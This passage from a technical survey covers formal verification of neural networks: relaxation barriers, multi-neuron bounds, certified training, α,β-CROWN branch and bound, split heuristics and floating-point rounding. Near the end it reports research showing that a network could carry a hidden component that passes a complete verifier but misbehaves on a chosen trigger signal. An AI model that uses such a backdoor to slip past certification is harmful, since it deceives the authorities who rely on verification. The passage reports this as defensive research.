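| Linear program with triangles | −0.5 to 0.75 | unknown |
| Exact stars | 0 to 0.5 | holds |

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many such verifiers. Salman and colleagues showed that choosing better lines can improve their precision only up to a limit, because every method that relaxes each activation function separately, including intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly, gives bounds no better than the linear program with the triangles. The same limit applies to methods that use the dual form of the problem, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate category.

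They then measured how good the limit is. To get the tightest possible l and u, they solved a linear program for every neuron in the network. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They estimated each network's robust error, the share of test images for which the network is wrong or for which a small change can make it wrong. An attack gives a lower bound on this error because it may miss some changes, and a verifier gives an upper bound because it may fail to prove robustness that exists.

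The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The mixed-integer solver had a one-hour limit, so it gives only a range in two rows.

| Training | ε | Attack finds at least | Mixed-integer solver | Triangle linear program | Faster linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
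| To be verifiable | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the true robust error is at most 34.4%, but the best possible relaxation of single neurons can only prove an upper bound of 61.6%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but no method of this kind can prove it.

In another test, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε for which the relaxation could prove robustness with the smallest ε for which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 5 for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The test used only ten images, and some of the gap may come from the attack, which may not find the smallest harmful change.

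Current tools combine relaxations with splitting, so these experiments are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what verifiers can do. The limit, however, is a theorem, so it still holds for any verifier that relaxes each activation function separately and never splits.

### Getting past the barrier

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoided this limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle depends only on the total input a of a ReLU, not on the separate values that add up to it. Take a neuron that computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its total input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 this allows h to be 0.5, although the neuron outputs 0. But h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂ also hold, because x₁ and x₂ are each at most 1. Adding both inequalities to the relaxation forces h to be 0 at that point.

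A neuron with many inputs may have exponentially many such inequalities. Instead of listing them all, their algorithm solves the looser problem, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it and repeats. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

This doesn't help with the example network, where each ReLU has only the one input x and the new relaxation is the triangle again. The missing information there is about how the two ReLUs relate to each other. Because ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5) never differ by more than 0.5,

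p − q ≤ 0.5.

Together with q ≥ 0, this gives z = p − 2q ≤ 0.5 − q ≤ 0.5, the exact maximum. So one inequality involving both neurons is enough to prove z ≤ 0.6. Verifiers such as kPoly and PRIMA look for such inequalities among groups of neurons. They can't simply do so for all neurons together, because computing the tightest convex description of a whole network is as hard as answering the original question.

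Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared several relaxations on the first 1,000 images of the MNIST test set. The table gives the number of images for which each method proved robustness on two fully connected networks, one with six layers of 100 ReLUs and the other with nine layers of 200, and on a larger convolutional network. They took the kPoly results from the kPoly paper.

| Method | 6 × 100 (ε = 0.026) | 9 × 200 (ε = 0.015) | Convolutional (ε = 0.3) |
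|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 652 |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 307 | 743 |
| New inequalities, fast version | 279 | 392 | 691 |
| New inequalities, linear program | 429 | 528 | 771 |
| kPoly, groups of neurons | 441 | 506 | 736 |
| Images that an attack could not break | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On the two fully connected networks, the fast version beat the triangle linear program, so the barrier does limit verification in practice, and avoiding it needn't take long. The fast version averaged less than a minute per image on all the networks they tested, while the triangle linear program took 47 minutes per image on the nine-layer network. But on the fully connected networks, even the best methods proved robustness for only 52% and 58% of the images that the attack failed to break, compared with 93% on the convolutional network.

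Inequalities for groups of neurons take time to compute, and many of them are useless. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons in one layer at a time. To choose these neurons, they adapt a rule that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. If a neuron is a good candidate for splitting, its relaxation is probably loose, so a tighter one should help. The groups have to be small because the number of coefficient patterns grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

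In one worked example, the property to prove is that a network with five hidden neurons never outputs a negative number. DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so it narrowly fails to prove this. Adding eight inequalities for one pair of neurons tightens the bounds to 0.1 and 26.1, which proves the property.

Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, which normally begins with DeepPoly's bounds, and ran it on 344 robustness queries with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone, 301 with inequalities for selected neurons, and 94 with inequalities for nearly all neurons. The differences varied from network to network:

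- On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the three versions solved 33, 98 and 0 of 100 queries.
- On a network that includes multiplication and softmax, they solved 10, 29 and all 36 of 36 queries. Here the extra inequalities for nearly all neurons were worth their cost.

All the networks classify MNIST digits and have fewer than 1,000 hidden neurons. The researchers built the version for nearly all neurons themselves and leave a comparison with PRIMA to future work, so the 94 shouldn't count against multi-neuron methods in general. Marabou also splits neurons after computing these bounds, so many of the 301 answers came from the relaxation and the search together.

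### Training networks to be verifiable

How loose a relaxation is depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. For x between −1 and 1, the following network has exactly the same outputs as the example network:

z = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x))

The outputs of the inner ReLUs lie in [0, 0.5] and [0, 1.5], so the input to the outer ReLU lies in [−1.5, 0.5] and z lies in [0, 0.5]. Plain intervals now give the exact answer, which proves both z ≤ 0.6 and z ≤ 0.5.

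Developers can therefore look for weights that make the network easy to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output on each example. Training for verifiability computes a bound on the worst output in a region around the example and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. The network then learns to behave well in a way that the relaxation can be used to verify.

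The last row of the robust-error table shows the effect. With the same architecture and ε = 0.1, the faster linear bounds gave an upper estimate of 71.3% for the network trained on adversarial examples, but 18.3% for the one trained with such bounds. The exact error of the second network was 14.5%, so only about 4% of the images were robust without the incomplete verifier being able to prove it. The mixed-integer solver also finished within its time limit on this network, so making a network easier to bound helps complete verifiers too.

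The convolutional network in the comparison by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues was also trained this way, using a method called DiffAI. DeepPoly proved robustness for 78% of the images that survived the attack on this network, compared with 19% for the network with six layers of 100 ReLUs, even though the changes allowed for the convolutional network were more than ten times as large. A fast incomplete verifier may be enough for a network trained this way.

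Training doesn't need a precise relaxation. Salman and colleagues cite Gowal and others, who in 2018 trained with intervals, the loosest bounds, and achieved the best verified accuracy at the time after careful tuning.

Making the networks verifiable reduced their accuracy in the 2019 experiments. The verifiable network for ε = 0.1 misclassified 4.1% of unaltered images, compared with 3.3% after adversarial training and 2.1% after ordinary training. The error rate was much higher for larger regions, reaching 39% for ε = 0.3 and 68% for ε = 0.4, so a proof that these networks are stable has little practical value for reading digits.

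### Under-approximation

One can also approximate the reachable set from the inside. Every point in such an under-approximation is a real output, so if any point lies outside Y, the property is false. If all of them lie inside Y, the network may still have outputs outside Y that the set misses. Under-approximation can therefore refute a property but can't prove it, the reverse of what an enclosure can do.

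UR4NNV, the verifier by Liang and colleagues, follows the exact method for ReLU networks, except that when an unstable ReLU cuts a polytope in two, it keeps one part at random and discards the other. It also replaces each corner on the discarded side with a single point on the cut, so the number of corners never grows. Each run therefore computes only a small piece of the true reachable set. The verifier repeats this with new random choices until it finds a violation or reaches a limit.

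On the example network, a run that keeps the first ReLU on and the second off can reach outputs up to 0.5, which disproves z ≤ 0.4. A run with both off reaches only z = 0. For z ≤ 0.6, no run can find a violation, and the verifier cannot confirm that it has covered every output.

Liang and colleagues tested 44 combinations of aircraft network and property, and the network violates the property in 43 of them. UR4NNV found 39 of these violations with a limit of one minute, though they counted a violation as found if any of 20 runs found it. Marabou settled all 44 cases but took far longer. Running UR4NNV first and Marabou only on the remaining cases cut the total time from 52,515 to 10,861 seconds.

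Zonotopes, DeepPoly's bounds and NNV's enclosing stars returned "unknown" all 44 times. This is weak evidence against them, since no sound enclosure could have proved the 43 false properties. A fairer comparison would have included a gradient attack, which also looks only for violations.

When UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports a confidence level that the property holds. It computes this by running the network on random inputs and counting how many outputs fall within the smallest convex set around all the pieces it has found. This measures how much of the typical output the search has covered, not the probability that the property holds. Reluplex had proved property 6 on one aircraft network, and UR4NNV's confidence there was around 40%. Its confidence was also around 40% for property 7 on another network, although Marabou and exact stars had both shown that property to be false.

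The paper also proves a "completeness guarantee" for its treatment of ReLUs, but the guarantee is only that infinitely many runs would together cover the whole output region. A complete verifier has to finish, and no finite number of UR4NNV runs without a violation proves that the property holds.

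## α,β-CROWN: regaining completeness by branch and bound

Without splitting, the best linear bounds on the example network z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) prove only that z ≤ 0.75, which isn't enough to show z ≤ 0.6. Bounds are usually tighter over a smaller set of inputs, so branch and bound splits any problem that the bounds can't settle and bounds each part separately. α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers of this kind, adds branch and bound to CROWN's linear bounds.

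### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the network's output on it.
2. If the bounds prove the property there, discard the subproblem.
3. If the verifier has found an input that breaks the property, stop and answer "violated".
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two and put both parts on the list.

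If the list runs empty, the answer is "holds", because the discarded parts together cover all of X.

On the example network, with p and q again for the outputs of the two ReLUs, the first bound is 0.75. As in the nnenum example, the verifier then splits on the first ReLU:

- If it is off, z = 0.
- If it is on, x lies between 0 and 1 and p = x. The second ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier uses the lower bound q ≥ α(x − 0.5). This gives z ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = α + (1 − 2α)x. The right-hand side is α at x = 0 and 1 − α at x = 1, so the best slope is α = 0.5, and z is at most 0.5.

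The upper bounds 0 and 0.5 prove both z ≤ 0.6 and z ≤ 0.5. The second ReLU is still unstable in the second branch, but the verifier doesn't need to split it.

Verifiers look for counterexamples in different ways. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a simple version that answers "violated" only when the bounds show that every input in some subproblem breaks the property. In the experiments in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN first tried an adversarial attack, then computed bounds without splitting, and split only if both failed.

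### One search behind many verifiers

Davis and colleagues credit Bunel, Lu and others with a unified view in which complete verifiers are all forms of branch and bound. They differ in how they rule out a subproblem and in what they split:

| Verifier | How it rules out a subproblem | What it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | simplex on the linear constraints | a ReLU, after repeated repairs |
| Mixed-integer solver | linear program with fractional d | a 0-or-1 variable d, one per unstable ReLU |
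| NeuralSAT | over-approximation and linear programming | a ReLU |
| ReluVal | intervals | the input region |
| nnenum | zonotopes and other coarse sets | a star, where a ReLU's input is zero |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with adjustable parameters | a ReLU or the input region |

The table covers both satisfiability and reachability methods but omits some details that matter in practice, such as the clauses NeuralSAT learns and the repairs that can lead Reluplex to a counterexample without any split.

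### Adjustable slopes

The α in the tool's name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. In the example, the second branch needed a slope of 0.5. DeepPoly's rule would have given 0, because the second ReLU's input range extends as far below zero as above it. The bound would then have been 1, and the verifier would have had to split again.

α-CROWN treats every such slope as a number to optimise. It computes how the final bound would change if each slope changed slightly, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and repeats. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps and remain sound. Good slopes take some time to find, but they can save a great many splits.

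### Multipliers that enforce the splits

A split adds a condition to each branch, such as "this ReLU's input is at least 0". In the example network, the condition concerns only x, so the verifier can shorten the interval. In an image classifier, a ReLU's input is a weighted sum of many pixels, so the condition cuts the box of allowed images at an angle, and the remaining region is no longer a box. CROWN's last step maximizes a linear function over a box, so it cannot account for the cut.

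To see what this costs, split the example network on the second ReLU instead, and keep the full interval from −1 to 1. In the branch where that ReLU is on, q = x − 0.5. With the usual upper line for the first ReLU,

z ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x.

At x = −1 the right-hand side is 3, which is worse than the bound of 0.75 before the split. But x = −1 is outside this branch, since the second ReLU is on only when x is at least 0.5.

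Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with a multiplier β for each split. In this branch x − 0.5 is never negative, so one can add β(x − 0.5) to the right-hand side, for any β ≥ 0, and still have a valid upper bound:

z ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x + β(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 0.5β + (β − 1.5)x

Outside the branch, x − 0.5 is negative and the new term lowers the line, so inputs there no longer loosen the bound. Over the whole interval, the right-hand side is at most 1.5 − 0.5β + |β − 1.5|. This is smallest at β = 1.5, where it equals 0.75. The variable β is a Lagrange multiplier, and using one is a standard way to replace a constraint with a penalty.

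The verifier optimises the multipliers together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting problem is equivalent to the linear program with the split conditions added as constraints. In the example, that program also gives 0.75 if it keeps the old range for the first ReLU. Recomputing the range gives a better result, because x is at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is always on and z = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. β-CROWN tightens the ranges of hidden neurons along with the final bound, so it generally gives a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps those ranges fixed.

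### Why graphics processors suit this

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Bounding a subproblem takes a series of matrix multiplications, much like running the network, so a verifier can bound thousands of subproblems in parallel. Linear programming is harder to parallelize, because each pivot in the simplex method depends on the one before. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), calling a linear programming solver from a GPU-based verifier also wastes time on coordination between the CPU and the GPU.

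Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions that use linear programs. They measured this on a common set of queries about CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Part of the gain comes from the hardware rather than tighter bounds.

If the search runs out of time, the worst bound among the remaining subproblems is still valid for the whole problem and may be much better than the initial bound. Used this way as an incomplete verifier, β-CROWN proved robustness for more images than a method based on semidefinite programming, in about a thousandth of the time. Semidefinite relaxations are slower but usually tighter.

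α,β-CROWN has gained other components since. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' own list, which includes cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The addition for 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem where no counterexample can exist. The developers say that it cut running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a control system is stable.

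### ReLU splits have to end

ReLU splitting terminates for the same reason as in Reluplex. With n unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^n fully split cases, and a linear program can settle each one.

This argument works only if the verifier solves the fully split cases exactly. It isn't enough that every ReLU has become linear. The table gives all four cases for the example network, with x allowed to range from −1 to 1 unless a condition restricts it:

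| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for z | Upper bound without the conditions | Upper bound with the best multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x | 1 | 0.5 |
| on | on | 1 − x | 2 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 1 − 2x | 3 | as low as one likes |

A verifier that ignored the conditions would have three bounds above 0.6 and nothing left to split, so it could never prove z ≤ 0.6.

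The last row is the pattern that no input produces. With one multiplier for each condition, the bound becomes

z ≤ 1 − 2x − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5).

Choosing β₁ = β₂ − 2 makes the terms in x cancel and leaves 1 − 0.5β₂, which falls without limit as β₂ grows. This can happen only if the case contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that bound propagation without multipliers misses many such cases, leaving the verifier incomplete unless it runs a separate, computationally intensive check.

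Ignoring the conditions can even produce a wrong answer. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for branch and bound that answers "violated" if a fully split case still has a failing bound. This is correct when the bounds are exact, but with the bounds in the fourth column, the pseudocode would declare z ≤ 0.6 violated although the property holds.

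Even with multipliers, the completeness argument does not quite cover a program that takes a limited number of optimisation steps. When both ReLUs are on, the bound for a given β is 1 − 0.5β + |β − 1|. Any β from about 0.94 to 1.2 is enough to prove z ≤ 0.6, but proving z ≤ 0.5 requires β = 1 exactly. An optimiser that stops at 0.99 gets a bound of 0.515. To be complete in the strict sense, the verifier has to finish such cases with an exact linear program or an equivalent method.

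### Input splits may never end

A verifier can also split the input region and leave the ReLUs alone. Take plain intervals as the bounds and halve any interval that they can't settle. For inputs from a to b, the upper bound on the example network's output is ReLU(b) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5). The search for z ≤ 0.6 goes as follows:

| Interval | Upper bound on z | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | halve |
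| −1 to 0 | 0 | discard |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | halve |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | halve |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 | discard |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | halve |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.5 | discard |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.625 | halve |
| 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.5 | discard |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 | discard |

After five halvings, all six intervals are settled. For z ≤ 0.5, the same search never ends. One interval always runs from 0.5 to 0.5 + w for some width w, and its upper bound, 0.5 + w, stays above 0.5 however small w becomes.

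Intervals with repeated halving are not a complete algorithm under Boetius and colleagues' definition, although they give the method as an example of one. The definition requires an answer in finite time, and the query z ≤ 0.5 is a counterexample. Their main theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the quantity being checked never lies exactly on the threshold. The theorem concerns probabilistic verification, which asks, for instance, whether a network's output is safe with at least a certain probability. They consider the assumption only mildly restrictive, because one can always ask for slightly more than the threshold. But for the example network, that means replacing z ≤ 0.5 with something like z ≤ 0.499, which is false. The verifier would correctly answer "violated", and the user would still not know whether the original property holds.

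Repeated halving does achieve completeness up to a tolerance. To check z ≤ c with a tolerance ε > 0, the verifier stops as soon as it either proves z ≤ c + ε or finds an input where z is above c. If the true maximum lies between c and c + ε, either result is possible. The verifier always stops eventually if the bounds converge to the true output as the intervals shrink and every unresolved interval is eventually halved. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds converge in this way, as interval bounds do. For c = 0.5 on the example network, a tolerance of 0.1 takes the five halvings above and a tolerance of 0.001 takes 11.

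Better bounds don't remove the need for a tolerance, although they often help. With linear bounds and good slopes, a single halving at x = 0 proves z ≤ 0.5, because it happens to coincide with the split on the first ReLU. Now consider

z = ReLU(x − 1/3) − 0.5·ReLU(2x − 2/3).

The two terms cancel, so z is always 0 and z ≤ 0 holds. Repeatedly halving the interval from −1 to 1 never produces an endpoint at 1/3, so one interval always has 1/3 in its interior. On that interval, the upper line for the first ReLU is above zero at x = 1/3, while any lower line for the second is zero at that point, so the upper bound on z stays positive. Splitting on the sign of the ReLUs' inputs cuts the interval at 1/3 and settles the query.

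Input splitting also suits only networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes can double with each extra dimension. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, a reachability tool whose developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

### Curved activation functions

Splitting can't remove all the error for a curved activation function. The sigmoid,

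σ(a) = exp(a)/(1 + exp(a)),

rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Like the squared friction term in the car model, it isn't straight on any interval, so dividing a neuron's range into shorter intervals makes the linear bounds tighter but never exact. α,β-CROWN has a component called GenBaB that extends its branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, but for these there is no equivalent of the 2^n fully split cases.

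A network with two sigmoids shows the consequence. The sum z = σ(x) + σ(−x) equals 1 for every x, so z ≤ 1 holds. Suppose a verifier draws one line above σ(x) and another above σ(−x) on some interval. The two lines add up to at least 1 everywhere, and they could add up to exactly 1 everywhere only if both curves were straight. Sigmoid curves are not straight, so the upper bound is above 1 on every interval. The search therefore never proves z ≤ 1 on any interval, whereas the ReLU search for z ≤ 0.5 failed only near one point. Proving z ≤ 1.001 takes only finitely many splits.

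A person can prove z ≤ 1 with a line of algebra, so a cleverer algorithm might succeed where splitting fails. No one knows whether some algorithm can settle every query about sigmoid networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to one that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. A class of statements is decidable if some algorithm can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement in the class is true. Statements about the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparisons are decidable. Tarski's question, which is still unanswered, is whether they remain decidable if they can also use the exponential function.

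An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks. The condition y = σ(x) means the same as

(exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x),

which Tarski's language can express. A similar equation works for tanh, another common S-shaped activation function. So if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, a complete verifier for these networks exists, at least in principle.

The converse is harder, because a network can multiply a variable only by a fixed weight, whereas Tarski's statements can multiply two variables together. Isac and colleagues get around this with logarithms, since ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b) turns a product into a sum. To obtain a logarithm, they use a less common activation function called NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

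σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. With products available, a known theorem about a restricted version of the exponential function completes the proof. A complete verifier for networks that may contain ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

The full equivalence needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the proof shows only that a solution to Tarski's problem would give a complete verifier. A complete verifier might still be found without solving Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable. They knew of no algorithm that always terminates with a correct answer for smooth activation functions in general.

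Computing a network's largest output to within a given error has been proved NP-complete for a broad class of activation functions that includes ReLU and sigmoid. This approximate problem for smooth networks is therefore in the same complexity class as the exact problem for ReLU networks.

Isac and colleagues then show that verification reduces to reachability, meaning the question of whether a network's output can be at least 0. Extra neurons merge the conditions of a query into one, much as they did for 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5. Strict inequalities also need an extra input e, where 0 < e ≤ 1. For example, the query z > 0.5 becomes the question of whether z − 0.5 − e can be at least 0.

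This reduction is exact only if the solver has no tolerance. On the example network, z − 0.5 − e is always negative but gets arbitrarily close to 0, so a solver with any tolerance would report a false violation of z ≤ 0.5.

### Choosing what to split

For a complete verifier, the order of the splits affects the running time but not the answer. On the example network, splitting the first ReLU proves z ≤ 0.6 immediately. Splitting the second instead, without recomputing the first ReLU's range, gives a bound of 0.75 in both branches, no better than before.

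The usual baselines for choosing a split are BaBSR and filtered smart branching (FSB). BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. FSB uses those estimates to make a shortlist, tries each split on it, and keeps the one that improves the bound most.

Davis and colleagues look further ahead, scoring each candidate split only after trying it and then a second split in each resulting branch. In Marabou, a split that stabilises *a* other ReLUs in one branch and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favours even splits, because the harder branch of an uneven split would still take a long time. Stabilising five ReLUs in each branch scores about 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8. Looking ahead is slow, so they do it only for the first five levels of the search, where a bad choice does the most harm.

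They tested it in Marabou, starting from two existing rules, BaBSR and Marabou's own "pseudo-impact" rule, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The table gives the number of queries solved. NAP contains properties about patterns of neuron activity, and NN4Sys contains networks for use in computer systems.

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
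|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |

The abstract's figure of up to 57% more solved queries refers to the rise from 30 to 47 on NAP. Over all six benchmarks, the gain is about 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The NAP result is also sensitive to the depth setting. Marabou solved 47 queries at depth 5, but 36 at depths 4, 6 and 8, and 45 at depth 10. Individual queries can still benefit a lot. One from NN4Sys took 538 seconds without lookahead and 66 with it, including 7 for lookahead itself. But an easy NAP query took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2.

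In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 413 of the queries that needed splitting, compared with 411 for the existing rule, FSB. It also reduced the average time by 8% to 22%, depending on the network. The networks were larger image classifiers, including one for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 categories. Lookahead therefore helps in two very different verifiers, but mostly by saving time on queries they could already solve.

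Trial splits can also reveal ReLUs that can be fixed permanently. If a ReLU is always on in both branches of a trial, it is also always on before the split, so Marabou can fix it. Fixing these ReLUs saved 33 seconds per solved query on NN4Sys but no time on NAP. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN and call it unsound there, because α-CROWN's bounds can become looser after a split. But if each branch's bounds are valid, looser bounds should lead to fewer fixed ReLUs, not wrong answers.

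DRG-BaB, a method by Li and colleagues, chooses splits without any trials. When the bounds fail to prove a property, it runs the network on the input where the linear bound is worst. If the property fails there, the search ends. If it holds, the relaxation is too loose at that input, and DRG-BaB looks for the ReLUs responsible.

In one example, one ReLU has inputs from −2 to 18 and another has inputs from −4 to 4. A rule based on width would split the first. But at the failing point, where the inputs are 8 and 0, the upper line is 1 above the true output for the first ReLU and 2 above it for the second. If both ReLUs have the same influence on the network's output, splitting the second is better.

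DRG-BaB counts only errors in the upper lines. The verifier can reduce errors in the lower lines by adjusting α, but the upper line depends only on the ends of the ReLU's range, so splitting is the main way to improve it. When Li and colleagues counted both kinds of error, the average number of branches for queries that both versions solved rose from 578 to 43,855 on one CIFAR-10 network.

Finding the worst input takes little computation because a linear function over a box always has its maximum at a corner. This gives no guidance on the example network, because the upper line for the first ReLU is exact at both corners, x = −1 and x = 1, so its error is 0. In a network with many inputs, a corner rarely puts every ReLU at the end of its range, so the method usually has nonzero errors to compare.

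The table gives mean solving times in seconds inside α,β-CROWN, with medians in brackets:

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 (8.1) | 7.1 (7.0) | 10.3 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 (4.4) | 30.9 (3.0) | 19.6 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 (3.9) | 29.4 (3.6) | 26.1 (4.4) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.5 (0.6) | 9.6 (0.6) | 8.4 (0.7) |

DRG-BaB has a lower median than FSB on all four networks, but a lower mean on only one. It is quicker on typical queries but slower on a few hard ones, which raise its mean. On the Wide network it needed an average of 52,884 branches, compared with 33,533 for BaBSR and 19,768 for FSB, even though its median was only 4.

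Another way to save time is to skip some of the bounding. Along a path of successive splits, bounding fails to verify most early subproblems and succeeds only on the last one. BMiner, by Ren and colleagues, therefore fixes several ReLUs at once, skipping the subproblems in between. If the deeper subproblem is verified, BMiner searches back along the path for the earliest point where the bounds suffice, because a proof there covers more cases.

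This works well if splits rarely make the bounds worse. With α,β-CROWN they sometimes do, because the verifier searches for new slopes after each split. Ren and colleagues found that, across five networks, the bound got no worse in 96.6% to 99.9% of single splits. On the worst network, however, only 72% of complete paths had no split that worsened the bound. Such a split may misdirect BMiner's search and waste time, but it doesn't affect soundness, because every remaining case still needs its own proof. On 500 queries about MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BMiner cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

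## Floating-point arithmetic and wrong answers from complete verifiers

Completeness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but in practice both the network and the verifier usually round. A verifier that has been proved complete can therefore report that a false property holds, either because of rounding errors in its own calculations or because the network it analysed differs slightly from the one that runs. Programming mistakes can have the same effect.

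### How rounding changes a sum

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216) fits into this format, but just above that only the even ones do. The number 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that fit, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2^24. In single precision, therefore,

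(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0,

although the exact answer is 1. Doing the subtraction first gives the right answer, since (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

A neuron adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the software and the hardware. The weights alone therefore don't determine exactly what a deployed network computes.

The example network z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) happens to be immune. Its constants are so convenient that single precision gives the exact output for every x it can represent between −1 and 1. The equivalent network from the discussion of training,

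z = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)),

is less fortunate. At x = 2^(−30), the computer rounds 0.5 − x to 0.5, so z comes out as 0 instead of 2^(−30). The two networks are the same function on the real numbers but not on a computer. This matters because verifiers often use such equivalences to simplify a network before they analyse it.

### Wrong proofs from a complete verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that rounding inside a verifier can hide a large error. They designed small networks known to have counterexamples and tested them with MIPVerify, the complete verifier that uses the mixed-integer encoding. They tried 8,500 combinations of two design parameters with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify reported every time that there was no counterexample.

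In these cases, the networks' true behaviour differed radically from what the solvers had calculated. Zombori and colleagues also showed that someone could hide such a component in a larger network, which would then pass verification but misbehave when it received a chosen signal. That would be a serious problem for an authority that certifies networks from developers it doesn't trust. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

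A verifier can produce a wrong proof even when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained ordinary image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks and did not modify them afterwards. They looked for images that MIPVerify certified as robust with almost no margin, then searched for a permitted change that made the network give a wrong label when run. They used 32 starting images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, all available in PyTorch. The table gives the number of images for which they found a wrong proof.

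| How the convolutions ran | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

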